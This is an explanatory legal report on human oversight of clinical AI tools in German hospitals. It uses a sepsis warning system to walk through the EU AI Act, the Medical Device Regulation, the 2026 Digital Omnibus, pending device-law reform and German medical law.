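# Human oversight of AI in healthcare under EU and German law

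## The EU and German rules that apply to AI in a German clinic

Software on a German hospital ward monitors each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory values. It warns the physician on duty that one patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, so early antibiotics may save the patient. But antibiotics have side effects and promote resistance, and the warning may be wrong. The physician can treat at once, examine the patient and order more tests, or dismiss the warning.

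A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or a recommendation for diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Human oversight means the ability and duty of people to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system in use. In Germany, both EU law and German medical law apply to this oversight. EU law deals mainly with the software and the organisations that make and use it, while German medical law deals with the treatment, and most of its rules do not mention AI. In *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung*, a talk to physicians in North Rhine, Eichelberger (2024) listed contract law, professional law, device law, health insurance law, data protection and the AI Act among the relevant fields.

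### The laws that meet at the bedside

The EU amended the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. If the ward's sepsis tool is high-risk under the Act, its maker must build it so that people can oversee it, and the hospital must put capable people in charge of it. High-risk systems are the permitted AI systems with the strictest requirements. They include most diagnostic and treatment software, a point the law firm Taylor Wessing regards as settled since the political agreement on the Omnibus in May 2026. According to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rules for AI in medical devices apply only from 2 August 2028.

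The MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, is the EU law on the safety and marketing of medical devices, including software. It requires software to be safe and to perform as its manufacturer promises before it reaches the ward. For medium- and high-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses this before sale. The MDR puts its safety duties on manufacturers. Ebers (2024) points out in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation* that professional users such as physicians have no harmonised EU-wide duties for medical devices. The simplification of the MDR set out in the European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025) would not by itself turn it into a law on medical practice.

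The sepsis tool also needs patient data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Its Article 9 forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical necessity, according to *Rechtsrahmen für Daten & KI im Gesundheitswesen*, a guide from the German research project KI-AIM. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Who enforces data protection depends on who owns the hospital. Catholic and Protestant hospitals follow their churches' own data protection laws, which closely resemble the GDPR, and church authorities supervise them.

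In German law, sections 630a to 630h of the Civil Code (BGB) govern the treatment contract. They set the standard of care at what a competent specialist would have done, require the patient's informed consent, and determine who must prove what in court if the patient suffers harm. Tort law also gives the patient a claim against whoever negligently caused an injury, so the physician on duty may be personally liable even though the patient's contract is with the hospital.

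Germany has a model professional code for physicians, which the regional chambers of physicians turn into binding rules. A chamber can discipline a physician even if no patient has sued. The code does not rule out the use of technology between physician and patient. Section 7(4), which Eichelberger quotes, permits treatment solely by telephone or video in individual cases if it is medically justifiable, the physician takes due care and the patient knows what is special about remote treatment.

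Statutory health insurance law, in the fifth book of the Social Code (SGB V), covers most people in Germany. It determines which services the insurers pay for and who may perform them. In principle, physicians provide medical treatment, and helpers act on a physician's orders and under the physician's responsibility. These rules govern payment, so a hospital that organises care around an AI tool in a way that SGB V does not recognise may not be paid for that care.

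The ordinance for operators of medical devices (Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung), which Germany reissued in February 2025, covers the daily running of a device after purchase, which the MDR mostly leaves out. For the sepsis software, this includes maintenance, IT security checks and staff instruction. According to the Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte's *Übersicht der neuen Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung (MPBetreibV)* (2025), staff now need new instruction after every update that more than slightly changes how they use the software. The health ministry's reason was that an update can alter input fields, warnings or control algorithms, and staff should not discover such changes while treating a patient.

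### Which law prevails

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so it needs no German statute to take effect. If a German rule contradicts the regulation, courts and authorities must not apply the German rule. German lawyers call this *Anwendungsvorrang* (precedence in application). The German rule remains valid and still governs cases that the regulation does not cover. The KI-AIM guide describes this precedence for the GDPR, and it also applies to the AI Act and the MDR.

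That precedence applies only where the EU has power to legislate, and its power in health is limited. Ebers sets out how the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union divides that power. Article 168(4) allows common rules on the quality and safety of medicines and medical devices, while Article 168(7) leaves health policy, health services and medical care to the member states. As a result, European law governs devices and national law governs medical practice. In the sepsis case, European law covers the design of the tool, and German law determines whether the physician should have examined the patient before giving antibiotics.

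The AI Act only partly follows this split, because it regulates the hospital as well as the product. Its main legal basis is the EU's power over the internal market, not its health powers. A hospital therefore cannot cite Article 168(7) as an exemption from the Act. The Act would take precedence over a German provision that let hospitals use a high-risk tool without assigning anyone to oversee it.

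Such direct contradictions are rare. More often, German law adds to what EU law requires, and the hospital can comply with both. Article 26(3) of the Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, states that the hospital's duties to follow the instructions for use and to assign overseers are "without prejudice to other deployer obligations under Union or national law". German duties to examine, inform and document therefore still apply alongside the European ones.

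It is less certain how much Germany may add. Recital 1 of the AI Act states that the regulation prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A supporter of a uniform European market could argue from this that a German rule requiring a physician to confirm every AI finding illegally restricts use. The counterargument is that recitals explain a law but do not bind on their own, that Article 26(3) does bind, and that Article 168(7) ranks above both. This counterargument seems stronger for a general rule of medical law, such as the rule that a physician must answer for the diagnosis, whatever prompted it. It would be weaker for a statute that singled out AI, for instance by requiring two signatures on every AI alert but only one on every laboratory result.

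The EU laws also need rules on which takes precedence. Ebers complained in 2024 that the AI Act and the MDR apply side by side with no clause determining which prevails. On risk management, for example, the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act refers to "an appropriate balance" in the measures they take. Ebers argued that either could prevail as the more specific law, the MDR on devices or the AI Act on the hazards of AI. The EU chose neither option, and Recital 5 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the AI Act applies together with the product laws. It also provides for the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so duplicates can be removed one at a time. Where the Commission has not done this, a manufacturer has to satisfy both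 laws.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A tool that meets every oversight requirement therefore still needs a lawful basis for processing patient data.

### Who is who, and the two meanings of "Betreiber"

Each law has its own cast, and one organisation often holds several roles at once. In the sepsis case they fall out as follows.

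| Role | Law | In the sepsis case | German term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | MDR | The company that makes the tool and sells it under its name | Hersteller |
| Provider | AI Act | Usually the same company | Anbieter |
| Deployer | AI Act | The hospital, which uses the tool under its own authority | Betreiber |
| Device operator | Operators' ordinance | Whoever is responsible for running the hospital | Betreiber |
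| User | Operators' ordinance | The physician or nurse who uses the tool on the patient | Benutzer |
| Treating party | Civil Code | Usually the hospital, which promised the treatment | Behandelnder |

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting into service includes first use by the developer. A university hospital that builds a sepsis model and runs it on its own wards can therefore be both provider and deployer, with the duties of each.

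"Betreiber" appears twice in the table, with a different meaning each time. In the AI Act, it translates "deployer". Translating it back as "operator", as most dictionaries suggest, leads to the wrong definition, because the Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers and others. The German for that term is "Akteur", as Medienanstalt RLP's *Art. 3 Begriffsbestimmungen* (2025) shows. In German device law, "operator" is the right translation of "Betreiber", but the definition differs from the AI Act's definition of a deployer. The Bundesgesundheitsministerium (2024), the federal health ministry, defined the Betreiber in its November 2024 draft of the ordinance as the person or body responsible for running the health facility whose employees operate or use the product.

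In a hospital that buys its own software, the same body usually meets both tests, so the confusion does no harm. In other settings, different bodies can meet them. For example, a health insurer may supply a patient with a monitoring device for use at home. Under the ordinance, as the Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte explains, either the insurer or the supplier then has the operator's duties, depending on who owns the device and how the insurer pays for it. This remains so even if the patient brings the device into hospital and the staff use it. If the device contains a high-risk AI system, the hospital may well be the Betreiber under the AI Act, since its staff use the system under its authority, while the insurer or supplier is still the Betreiber under device law. For digital health applications, which are software that the statutory insurers pay for, the manufacturer itself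 can have the operator's duties, though under the AI Act it would be a provider.

The ministry also changed the ordinance's word for "user" in 2025, from "Anwender" to "Benutzer", because the MDR uses "Anwender" for laypeople too, whereas the ordinance addresses qualified staff.

### Review of each case and supervision of the system

People can oversee the sepsis tool in two ways, and much of the disagreement over AI in German medicine is about which one the law requires.

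One form of human oversight is case review, in which a person checks and approves every output before it affects a patient. A physician does this when they read a sepsis alert, examine the patient and only then order antibiotics. The other is system supervision, in which people monitor how the tool performs overall and step in when needed, without approving every output. A hospital team might compare each month's alerts with the patients who developed sepsis, look for wards where the tool performs badly, and switch it off if an update has made it worse.

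Reviewing each case can prevent a false alarm from harming a patient, provided the reviewer checks it carefully. People tend to rely too much on a machine's output even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Supervising the system can reveal patterns that no physician would notice from a single patient, but some patients will already have been affected by then. When the sepsis tool misses a case, it produces no alert for anyone to review. Unless a physician or nurse recognizes the illness independently, only supervision of the system will reveal the missed cases.

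The wording of the AI Act leans towards supervising the system rather than checking every result. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, requires that the people in charge be able to monitor a high-risk system and to override or stop it. The article requires a check of every result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm each match, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The legislators wrote no such rule for medical tools, which is a good but not conclusive argument that supervision is enough for them. The same article ties the oversight measures to the risk, autonomy and context of use, so supervision may be too little for a dangerous enough tool. It also mentions the ability to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which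 presupposes that somebody has seen the output.

Under German law, physicians may not hand their core tasks to others. Eichelberger explains that medical technology has so far raised no problem under this rule because a physician plans and starts the steps that the system carries out, monitors them and checks the results. This comes close to reviewing each case. Physicians have less of this control when a system does more on its own, and Eichelberger doubts whether such a system would still be merely the physician's tool. If German law does require a physician to check each result, Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves that duty in place. A hospital that only supervised the system, without checking each result, could then comply with the AI Act and still break German medical law.

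## Finding out whether a tool falls under the EU oversight duty, and from when

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to the sepsis tool only if it is a high-risk AI system, which for most medical software depends on device law. The manufacturer has to establish whether the software is a medical device, which risk class it belongs to, and whether that class requires a notified body. If the class requires one and the software uses AI, the tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Emergency triage tools can separately qualify as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. If a tool meets neither test, German medical law still governs the treatment, but the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply.

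### When software is a medical device

Under Article 2(1) of the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose in human beings, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Under Article 2(12), the label, instructions for use, advertising and clinical evaluation determine the intended purpose, not the manufacturer's private intentions. Software described as a documentation aid therefore has a medical purpose if its brochure promises earlier detection of sepsis.

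The leading case on decision support is *Snitem* (C-329/16), which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2017 under the directive that preceded the MDR. A French decree required makers of prescribing software to obtain a French certificate. Snitem, the French medical technology association, and Philips France challenged it. Philips sold an intensive care program that warned physicians of contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The program already carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. The Court held that software that uses a patient's own data to produce such warnings is a medical device in respect of that function, even if it does not act in or on the body. Once such a product has its CE mark, a member state may not require a further certificate.

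The Court also said that a program is not a medical device if it only stores and transmits patient data, or only displays the contraindications in a drug's own instructions. Each module must be classified separately, so a hospital information system can contain a module for interaction warnings that is a medical device and an appointment calendar that is not. An update that adds a function can turn ordinary software into a device.

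*Snitem* also limits what Germany may add to EU law. Germany could not require the sepsis tool to pass a German approval procedure before sale. But the case was about market access, and the Court did not rule on what a physician must do when the tool gives a warning.

Some medical devices are not AI systems. The AI Act's definition, in Osborne Clarke's amended text, covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A drug interaction checker that looks up two drugs in a table compiled by pharmacists is therefore a medical device under *Snitem* but probably not an AI system. A checker that uses a model trained on patient records to predict which combinations will cause harm is both a medical device and an AI system.

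### Rule 11 and the notified body

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the riskiest, and Rule 11 of its Annex VIII sets the class for software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

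A sepsis alert that prompts a physician to examine the patient fits class IIb better than class III under the non-binding software guidance of the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities. Under this guidance, the class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is. Software that itself makes the diagnosis in a critical situation is in class III, such as image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke. Software that steers the next steps in a critical situation is in IIb. A literal reading of Rule 11 is stricter and would put the sepsis tool in class III, because a wrong decision about sepsis can kill. Even under the guidance, a manufacturer who advertises the alert as a diagnosis would have a hard time defending class IIb.

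This distinction does not affect whether Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies, because classes IIa, IIb and III all need a notified body, and that alone makes an AI device high-risk. Manufacturers usually certify class I software themselves, in which case Article 6(1) does not apply. But Rule 11 puts any software that informs a diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so few clinical decision-support tools remain in class I. Taylor Wessing likewise expects only a narrow group of self-certified devices to fall outside Article 6(1).

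A hospital cannot reliably infer a tool's class under Rule 11 from an old declaration of conformity that lists it as class I. Under the earlier directive, manufacturers could place much decision-support software in that class. Transitional rules let many of those products stay on sale until the end of 2028, provided that the manufacturer has applied for certification under the MDR and does not significantly change the design or purpose.

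AI built into a larger device must also be a safety component to count. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed that term. Under recital 7, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that solely assists the user, speeds up the work or adds convenience no longer qualifies. Under the new Article 6(1b), however, a component still counts if its failure would endanger health. For example, a manufacturer may describe software that removes noise from CT images as performance optimisation, but if the software can erase a small tumour from the picture, it should still be a safety component. The sepsis tool does not have to meet this condition, because standalone software is itself the product.

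### Emergency triage

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches ambulances or sets their priority, and triage systems for emergency patients. These systems are high-risk regardless of their medical device class, so an ambulance dispatch program would fall under the oversight duty even if it is not a medical device.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to predict aspects of a person's health. Triage software will seldom be exempt, because a program that estimates from age, symptoms and pulse how urgently a patient needs a physician profiles the patient under this definition.

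Triage software for an emergency department is usually a medical device too, so both routes apply to it. Under Recital 18 of the Omnibus, the provider then follows the conformity assessment in device law, but the recital does not specify which start date applies. The wording favours the earlier date, which is the one for Annex III systems, because the software is high-risk under Annex III even if it is also a medical device. A manufacturer could argue, however, that it makes little sense to require compliance eight months before the rest of the device sector. A hospital that plans for the earlier date avoids the risk of complying too late.

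### Software that the hospital builds itself, and general chatbots

A university hospital may train its own sepsis model on its own records. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts such in-house devices from most of the regulation, including review by a notified body, if the hospital meets several conditions. It must meet the general safety requirements, run a quality management system and publish a declaration about the device. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. It must also explain why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

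Because no notified body has to assess it, the home-made sepsis model does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) and, on the article's wording, is not high-risk. That wording will probably prevail, because the legislators tied the classification to a required third-party assessment and not to the danger as such. One could still object that the same model would be high-risk if a company sold it, and that patients need the same protection in both cases. If the wording prevails, the hospital would be provider and deployer of an AI system without any of the high-risk duties of either role. But if a company brings an equivalent certified tool to market, the hospital can no longer justify its own and would need a notified body to keep it. The exemption does not help in-house emergency triage under the AI Act, since classification under Annex III does not depend on a notified body.

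General chatbots are outside both routes for a different reason, which is that their manufacturers do not intend them for a medical purpose. In *Brain Products* (C-219/11), a German case about a device that recorded brain signals, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Recital 19 of the MDR adds that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. A physician who asks a general chatbot about a differential diagnosis is therefore using a product that no notified body has examined for that use, and the hospital has no duty under Article 26 to appoint someone to oversee it. The hospital has more duties under the AI Act when it uses a certified sepsis tool than when it uses a chatbot to answer the same clinical question. Article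 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support the AI literacy of their staff, but, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, the amended article does not require any particular level of literacy.

The chatbot's status changes if someone gives it a medical purpose. The provider does this by advertising it for diagnosis, and a hospital can do it by, for instance, connecting a general model to its patient records and instructing it to propose treatments. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Under device law, the hospital would have made a device and would need either the in-house exemption or a full conformity assessment. The hospital's position is less clear if it merely allows its physicians to ask the chatbot clinical questions. Permission alone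 does not redesign the product, but a written protocol that requires the chatbot's use at every admission comes close to giving it a medical purpose.

### Five tools and their dates

The following table assumes that a company sells each tool and that the law stays as the Omnibus left it.

| Tool | Class under the MDR | Route to the oversight duty | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Usually IIb, III if it makes the diagnosis | Article 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |
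| Drug-interaction checker | IIa or higher if it uses the patient's data | Article 6(1) if it is an AI system; none if it only applies fixed rules | 2 August 2028, or never |
| Emergency triage | Usually IIb or III | Annex III, point 5(d), and usually Article 6(1) too | 2 December 2027 on the stricter reading |
| Dictation software | Not a device if it only turns speech into text | None | Never |
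| General chatbot | Not a device without a medical purpose | None | Never |

The entry for dictation software is the most likely to change. Many products now write a summary of the consultation instead of a transcript. A summary for the file is still documentation, but a product that also suggests a diagnosis or a dose has the same kind of function as Philips' program in *Snitem*.

The original AI Act would have applied the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to devices from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved the dates because the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up their authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its finding that standards and other aids were available. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and insisted on fixed dates.

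Notified bodies may not be ready by the fixed date on which the device duties begin. Recital 18 of the Omnibus lets notified bodies under device law assess high-risk AI systems, on certain conditions, for 18 months after the Omnibus enters into force. That period ends in late January 2028, half a year before the device duties begin. A notified body that wants to continue needs a designation under the AI Act by then, and a manufacturer whose notified body has none may have to find another in the remaining half year.

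### Tools already on the market

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus clarified that if a provider lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before that date, it can keep selling units of the same design without additional obligations.

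If a company makes the first sale of its sepsis tool to a hospital in Cologne in June 2028, a hospital in Leipzig that buys the same version in 2030 would still be exempt. The exemption covers hospitals as well as manufacturers because Article 111(2) refers to "operators", which include deployers. Neither hospital would have the oversight duties in Article 26, but a third hospital with a competitor's newer tool would have all of them.

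How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance would not end the exemption, but extending the tool to a new patient group probably would. The rule gives manufacturers a reason not to change old designs, even though the software should improve with new data.

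The 2024 text of Article 111(2) also sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities. Many German university hospitals are bodies under public law, but it is unsettled whether a hospital acts as a "public authority" when it treats patients. Private and church hospitals have no such deadline. German medical law has no exemption for older products, so the physician's duties of care apply to every tool today.

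### The reform that could take devices out

The dates for devices may never take effect. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and of the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, COM(2025) 1023. *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules. Article 4 of the proposal would change Annex I of the AI Act, the list of EU product laws, according to comments by the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026).

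The AI Act applies in full, alongside the product law, to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which currently include the MDR. Article 2(2) exempts products under the laws in Section B from almost all of the Act. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. Article 6(1) would still apply, so the sepsis tool would still be classed as "high-risk". The only other provisions that would apply are Article 60a on real-world testing, Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws, and, under certain conditions, the provisions on regulatory sandboxes.

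That list includes neither Article 14 nor Article 26, so the AI Act would no longer require the manufacturer to design the tool so that people can oversee it, or the hospital to assign competent people to oversee it. If the list is taken literally, the literacy duty in Article 4 would lapse too. A hospital would then have to support the AI literacy of staff who use dictation software but not of those who use the sepsis tool, although the German operators' ordinance would still require instruction on the device.

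Under the proposal, the oversight duties might still apply to emergency triage software, even though they would no longer apply to sepsis warnings. Article 2(2) applies to systems that are high-risk "in accordance with Article 6(1)", but triage software is also high-risk under Annex III, which the proposal's move between the two sections would not affect. A manufacturer would surely argue that the special rule for devices should prevail.

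The Commission could restore part of what lapses through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by a law. Machinery offers a precedent, since the Omnibus moved it to Section B in July 2026. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission must write the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14, into machinery law by 2 August 2028. If the Commission did the same for devices, manufacturers would again have to design for oversight, but under the MDR and with the notified body checking that they had done so.

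The hospital's duties are harder to restore. Article 26 is in Section 3 of the chapter, which the machinery model does not cover. The MDR has no harmonised duties for professional users that a delegated act could add to, and the EU treaties do not allow such acts to settle the essential elements of a law. Parliament and the Council could write a deployer duty into the MDR. Otherwise the matter would be left to Germany, which would have more room to legislate once the AI Act no longer regulated how hospitals use these tools, and the operators' ordinance would be the obvious place for such a duty.

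The Omnibus already offers a milder remedy for duplication by letting the Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act. The Commission must do so by 2 August 2027, and only for Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the limits could affect Article 14 but not Article 26. They must not lower the overall level of protection. The reform of device law would instead take medical devices almost entirely out of the AI Act.

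The Commission also wants to revise Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. Software that moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

### Where Parliament and the Council stand

IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* summarises Parliament's earlier attempt at this move, an amendment of March 2026 that would have transferred every product law in Section A to Section B. The Council wanted to keep the parallel requirements, and the final Omnibus moved only machinery.

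On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee voted on the device reform. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, warned the same day of "Ausnahmen vom AI Act" (exemptions from the AI Act). These accounts suggest that the committee kept some form of exemption for AI devices. The full chamber still has to vote to adopt Parliament's position. In its June 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU (2026) expected that vote in early 2027.

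The health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December, based on a compromise from the Irish presidency, as Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports. According to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026), the Council plans to "streamline" the rules for devices that use AI. This could mean either a complete move to Section B or a narrower exemption. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the same day, criticises lower safety requirements for AI, so the ministers seem to have gone beyond removing duplicate paperwork. In the spring, the Council had still defended parallel requirements.

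The Council would also end routine recertification every five years for most devices, with a single reassessment for higher-risk ones. This matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model's performance can decline as patients and hospital routines change. The Council's position also includes a tailored exemption for in-house devices that serve unmet clinical needs.

In its reaction to the Omnibus deal, MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, argues that putting the AI requirements in device law would avoid overlapping obligations while maintaining high standards. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends Parliament's position of March 2026 on the ground that the position neither deleted nor weakened the high-risk requirements for devices. The argument has some merit, because one assessment by a body that knows medical devices may well find more faults than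 two sets of documents about the same risks. But it depends on delegated acts that do not exist yet, and at best it covers the requirements for the product. It does not address the loss of Article 26, which never duplicated anything in the MDR.

The TÜV-Verband had been warning of a "Sektor-Exit" since September. Its statement *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* accuses the legislators of using the device reform to remove medical devices from the AI Act. In a statement of 8 December, the association also opposed a blanket lowering of testing requirements and proposed less testing and lower costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. It has a financial interest in the matter because TÜV companies earn money from assessments as notified bodies, while MedTech Europe's members pay for them. The European doctors' committee CPME and the consumer organisation BEUC, which do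 not sell assessments, also want to keep devices under the AI Act. For physicians, the strongest reason to keep them there is liability. If the manufacturer no longer has to make a tool's limits visible and the hospital no longer has to organise oversight, the physician still answers for the treatment under German law.

Parliament and the Council can begin negotiations once Parliament has adopted its position. If they finish in time for the reform to apply before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's oversight duties will never start for most medical devices. Taylor Wessing notes that the delegated acts and standards would also have to be in place by that date. If the reform applies before they are in place, there will be a period in which neither the AI Act nor the MDR contains specific rules on human oversight of a sepsis tool.

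## Building a tool that a clinician can oversee

As the law stands, a sepsis tool that first goes on sale on or after 2 August 2028 must meet Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, and Article 13 requires the information they need to do so. The two articles require a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but they do not prescribe a particular screen, accuracy level or type of explanation. The manufacturer has to work out how to meet them for a physician on night duty who has a warning on the screen and several patients waiting.

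### Aim, proportionality and division of work

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable tools in the user interface. If a physician had to click through four screens to dismiss a warning, oversight would be formally possible but hardly effective on a busy ward, where many physicians would accept the warning to save time or ignore it altogether.

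Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. With a sepsis warning, the most likely misuse is that staff stop looking for sepsis in patients without an alarm. The manufacturer may never have meant the tool to rule sepsis out, but it should expect some users to treat it that way. It can discourage this through the tool's design, for instance by never putting a green tick next to a patient below the alarm threshold.

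Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The sepsis tool has little autonomy, because nothing happens to the patient until a physician acts. If the same model also ordered antibiotics, a nurse might give the first dose before any physician had seen the warning, so the design would need a confirmation step. MDCG 2025-6 (Medical Device Coordination Group, 2025) adds that the design should include operational limits that the system cannot override. For the sepsis tool, this could mean that the software has no access to the ordering system and cannot change its own alarm threshold. The EU's AI Board also endorsed this guidance, which is not legally binding.

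Paragraph 3 also divides the work between manufacturer and hospital. The manufacturer must identify the oversight measures before sale and then build them into the product where technically feasible, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, software can detect that a patient has no recent value for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, and display this next to the warning. Only the hospital can decide who answers warnings at night and who compares them with the final diagnoses each month.

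The Act does not settle how much the manufacturer may leave to the hospital. The words "either one or both" in paragraph 3 suggest a free choice, but Article 9(5) requires the manufacturer to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use other controls, information and training for what remains. The Act is better read as limiting the choice in this way, so the manufacturer may not use the manual to make nurses look for missing values that the software could easily find.

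The AI Act does not require a second physician to confirm a sepsis warning, because the two-person check in paragraph 5 covers only biometric identification.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Under paragraph 4, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the tool can and cannot do and to notice when it malfunctions. The sepsis screen can show which patients the manufacturer tested the tool on and flag anyone outside that group, such as a child or a patient whose chemotherapy has lowered their white blood cell count. It should also show the age of the data, because otherwise a score based on a blood test from fourteen hours ago looks the same as one based on a fresh sample. A chart of warnings per ward helps reveal faults. If a ward that usually has ten warnings a day suddenly has none, the connection to the laboratory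 may have failed.

The overseers must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 of the Act requires only awareness, and *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), a paper by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), summarises the requirement the same way. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German association for electrical engineering, goes further and lists this ability as "Prevention of automation bias". Even under the Act's wording, a manufacturer would need to do more than print under every warning that AI can make mistakes, because physicians would soon stop reading that line and Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective.

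The wording and layout of the warning probably matter more. "Possible sepsis", followed by the findings for and against it, leaves more room for doubt than "Sepsis detected". The tool could also prompt physicians for their own assessment before showing a score, but this would delay a warning that is useful mainly because it comes early. Experiments are needed to determine which design reduces over-reliance.

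The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. After a warning, the physician needs to know how likely sepsis is and which values triggered the warning, and neither is obvious from the warning alone.

The overseers must also be free to decide against using the tool in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding a sepsis warning should take no more effort than accepting it. If acceptance takes one click and dismissal requires a written justification, the design pushes tired physicians to accept. The hospital can learn why physicians dismiss warnings from a short list of reasons that they can fill in later. A physician could override the output by entering a different risk level for the patient. Reversal is harder, because a warning may already have added "suspected sepsis" to the record or put a set of tests on the order list. If the physician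 rejects the warning, the software should help to withdraw these entries, or they may still be there when the patient moves to the next ward.

Finally, the overseers must be able to intervene or to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Just switching off the sepsis tool would be unsafe, because an empty list of warnings looks the same whether every patient is well or the software is off. When the tool is off, every screen should say so, and the hospital needs another way to look for sepsis. In other devices, a stop function can itself be dangerous. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose software should not allow people to intervene in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk.

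### What a sepsis warning means

An invented example shows how easily a physician can misread a warning. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The tool's sensitivity is 80%, so it raises an alarm for 80% of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, so it raises no alarm for 90% of the patients without it.

Of the 20 patients with sepsis, 16 get an alarm and the tool misses 4. Of the 980 without sepsis, 10% also get an alarm, which makes 98 false alarms. Although both accuracy figures sound high, only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are correct, because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it.

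The tool may still be useful. A patient's chance of having sepsis is 2% before an alarm and 14% after it. That justifies an examination, but alone it is a weak reason for antibiotics. Among the 886 patients without an alarm, 4 have sepsis, or about 1 in 220. The absence of an alarm is reassuring for a patient who seems well, but it should not outweigh a nurse's impression that a patient is getting worse.

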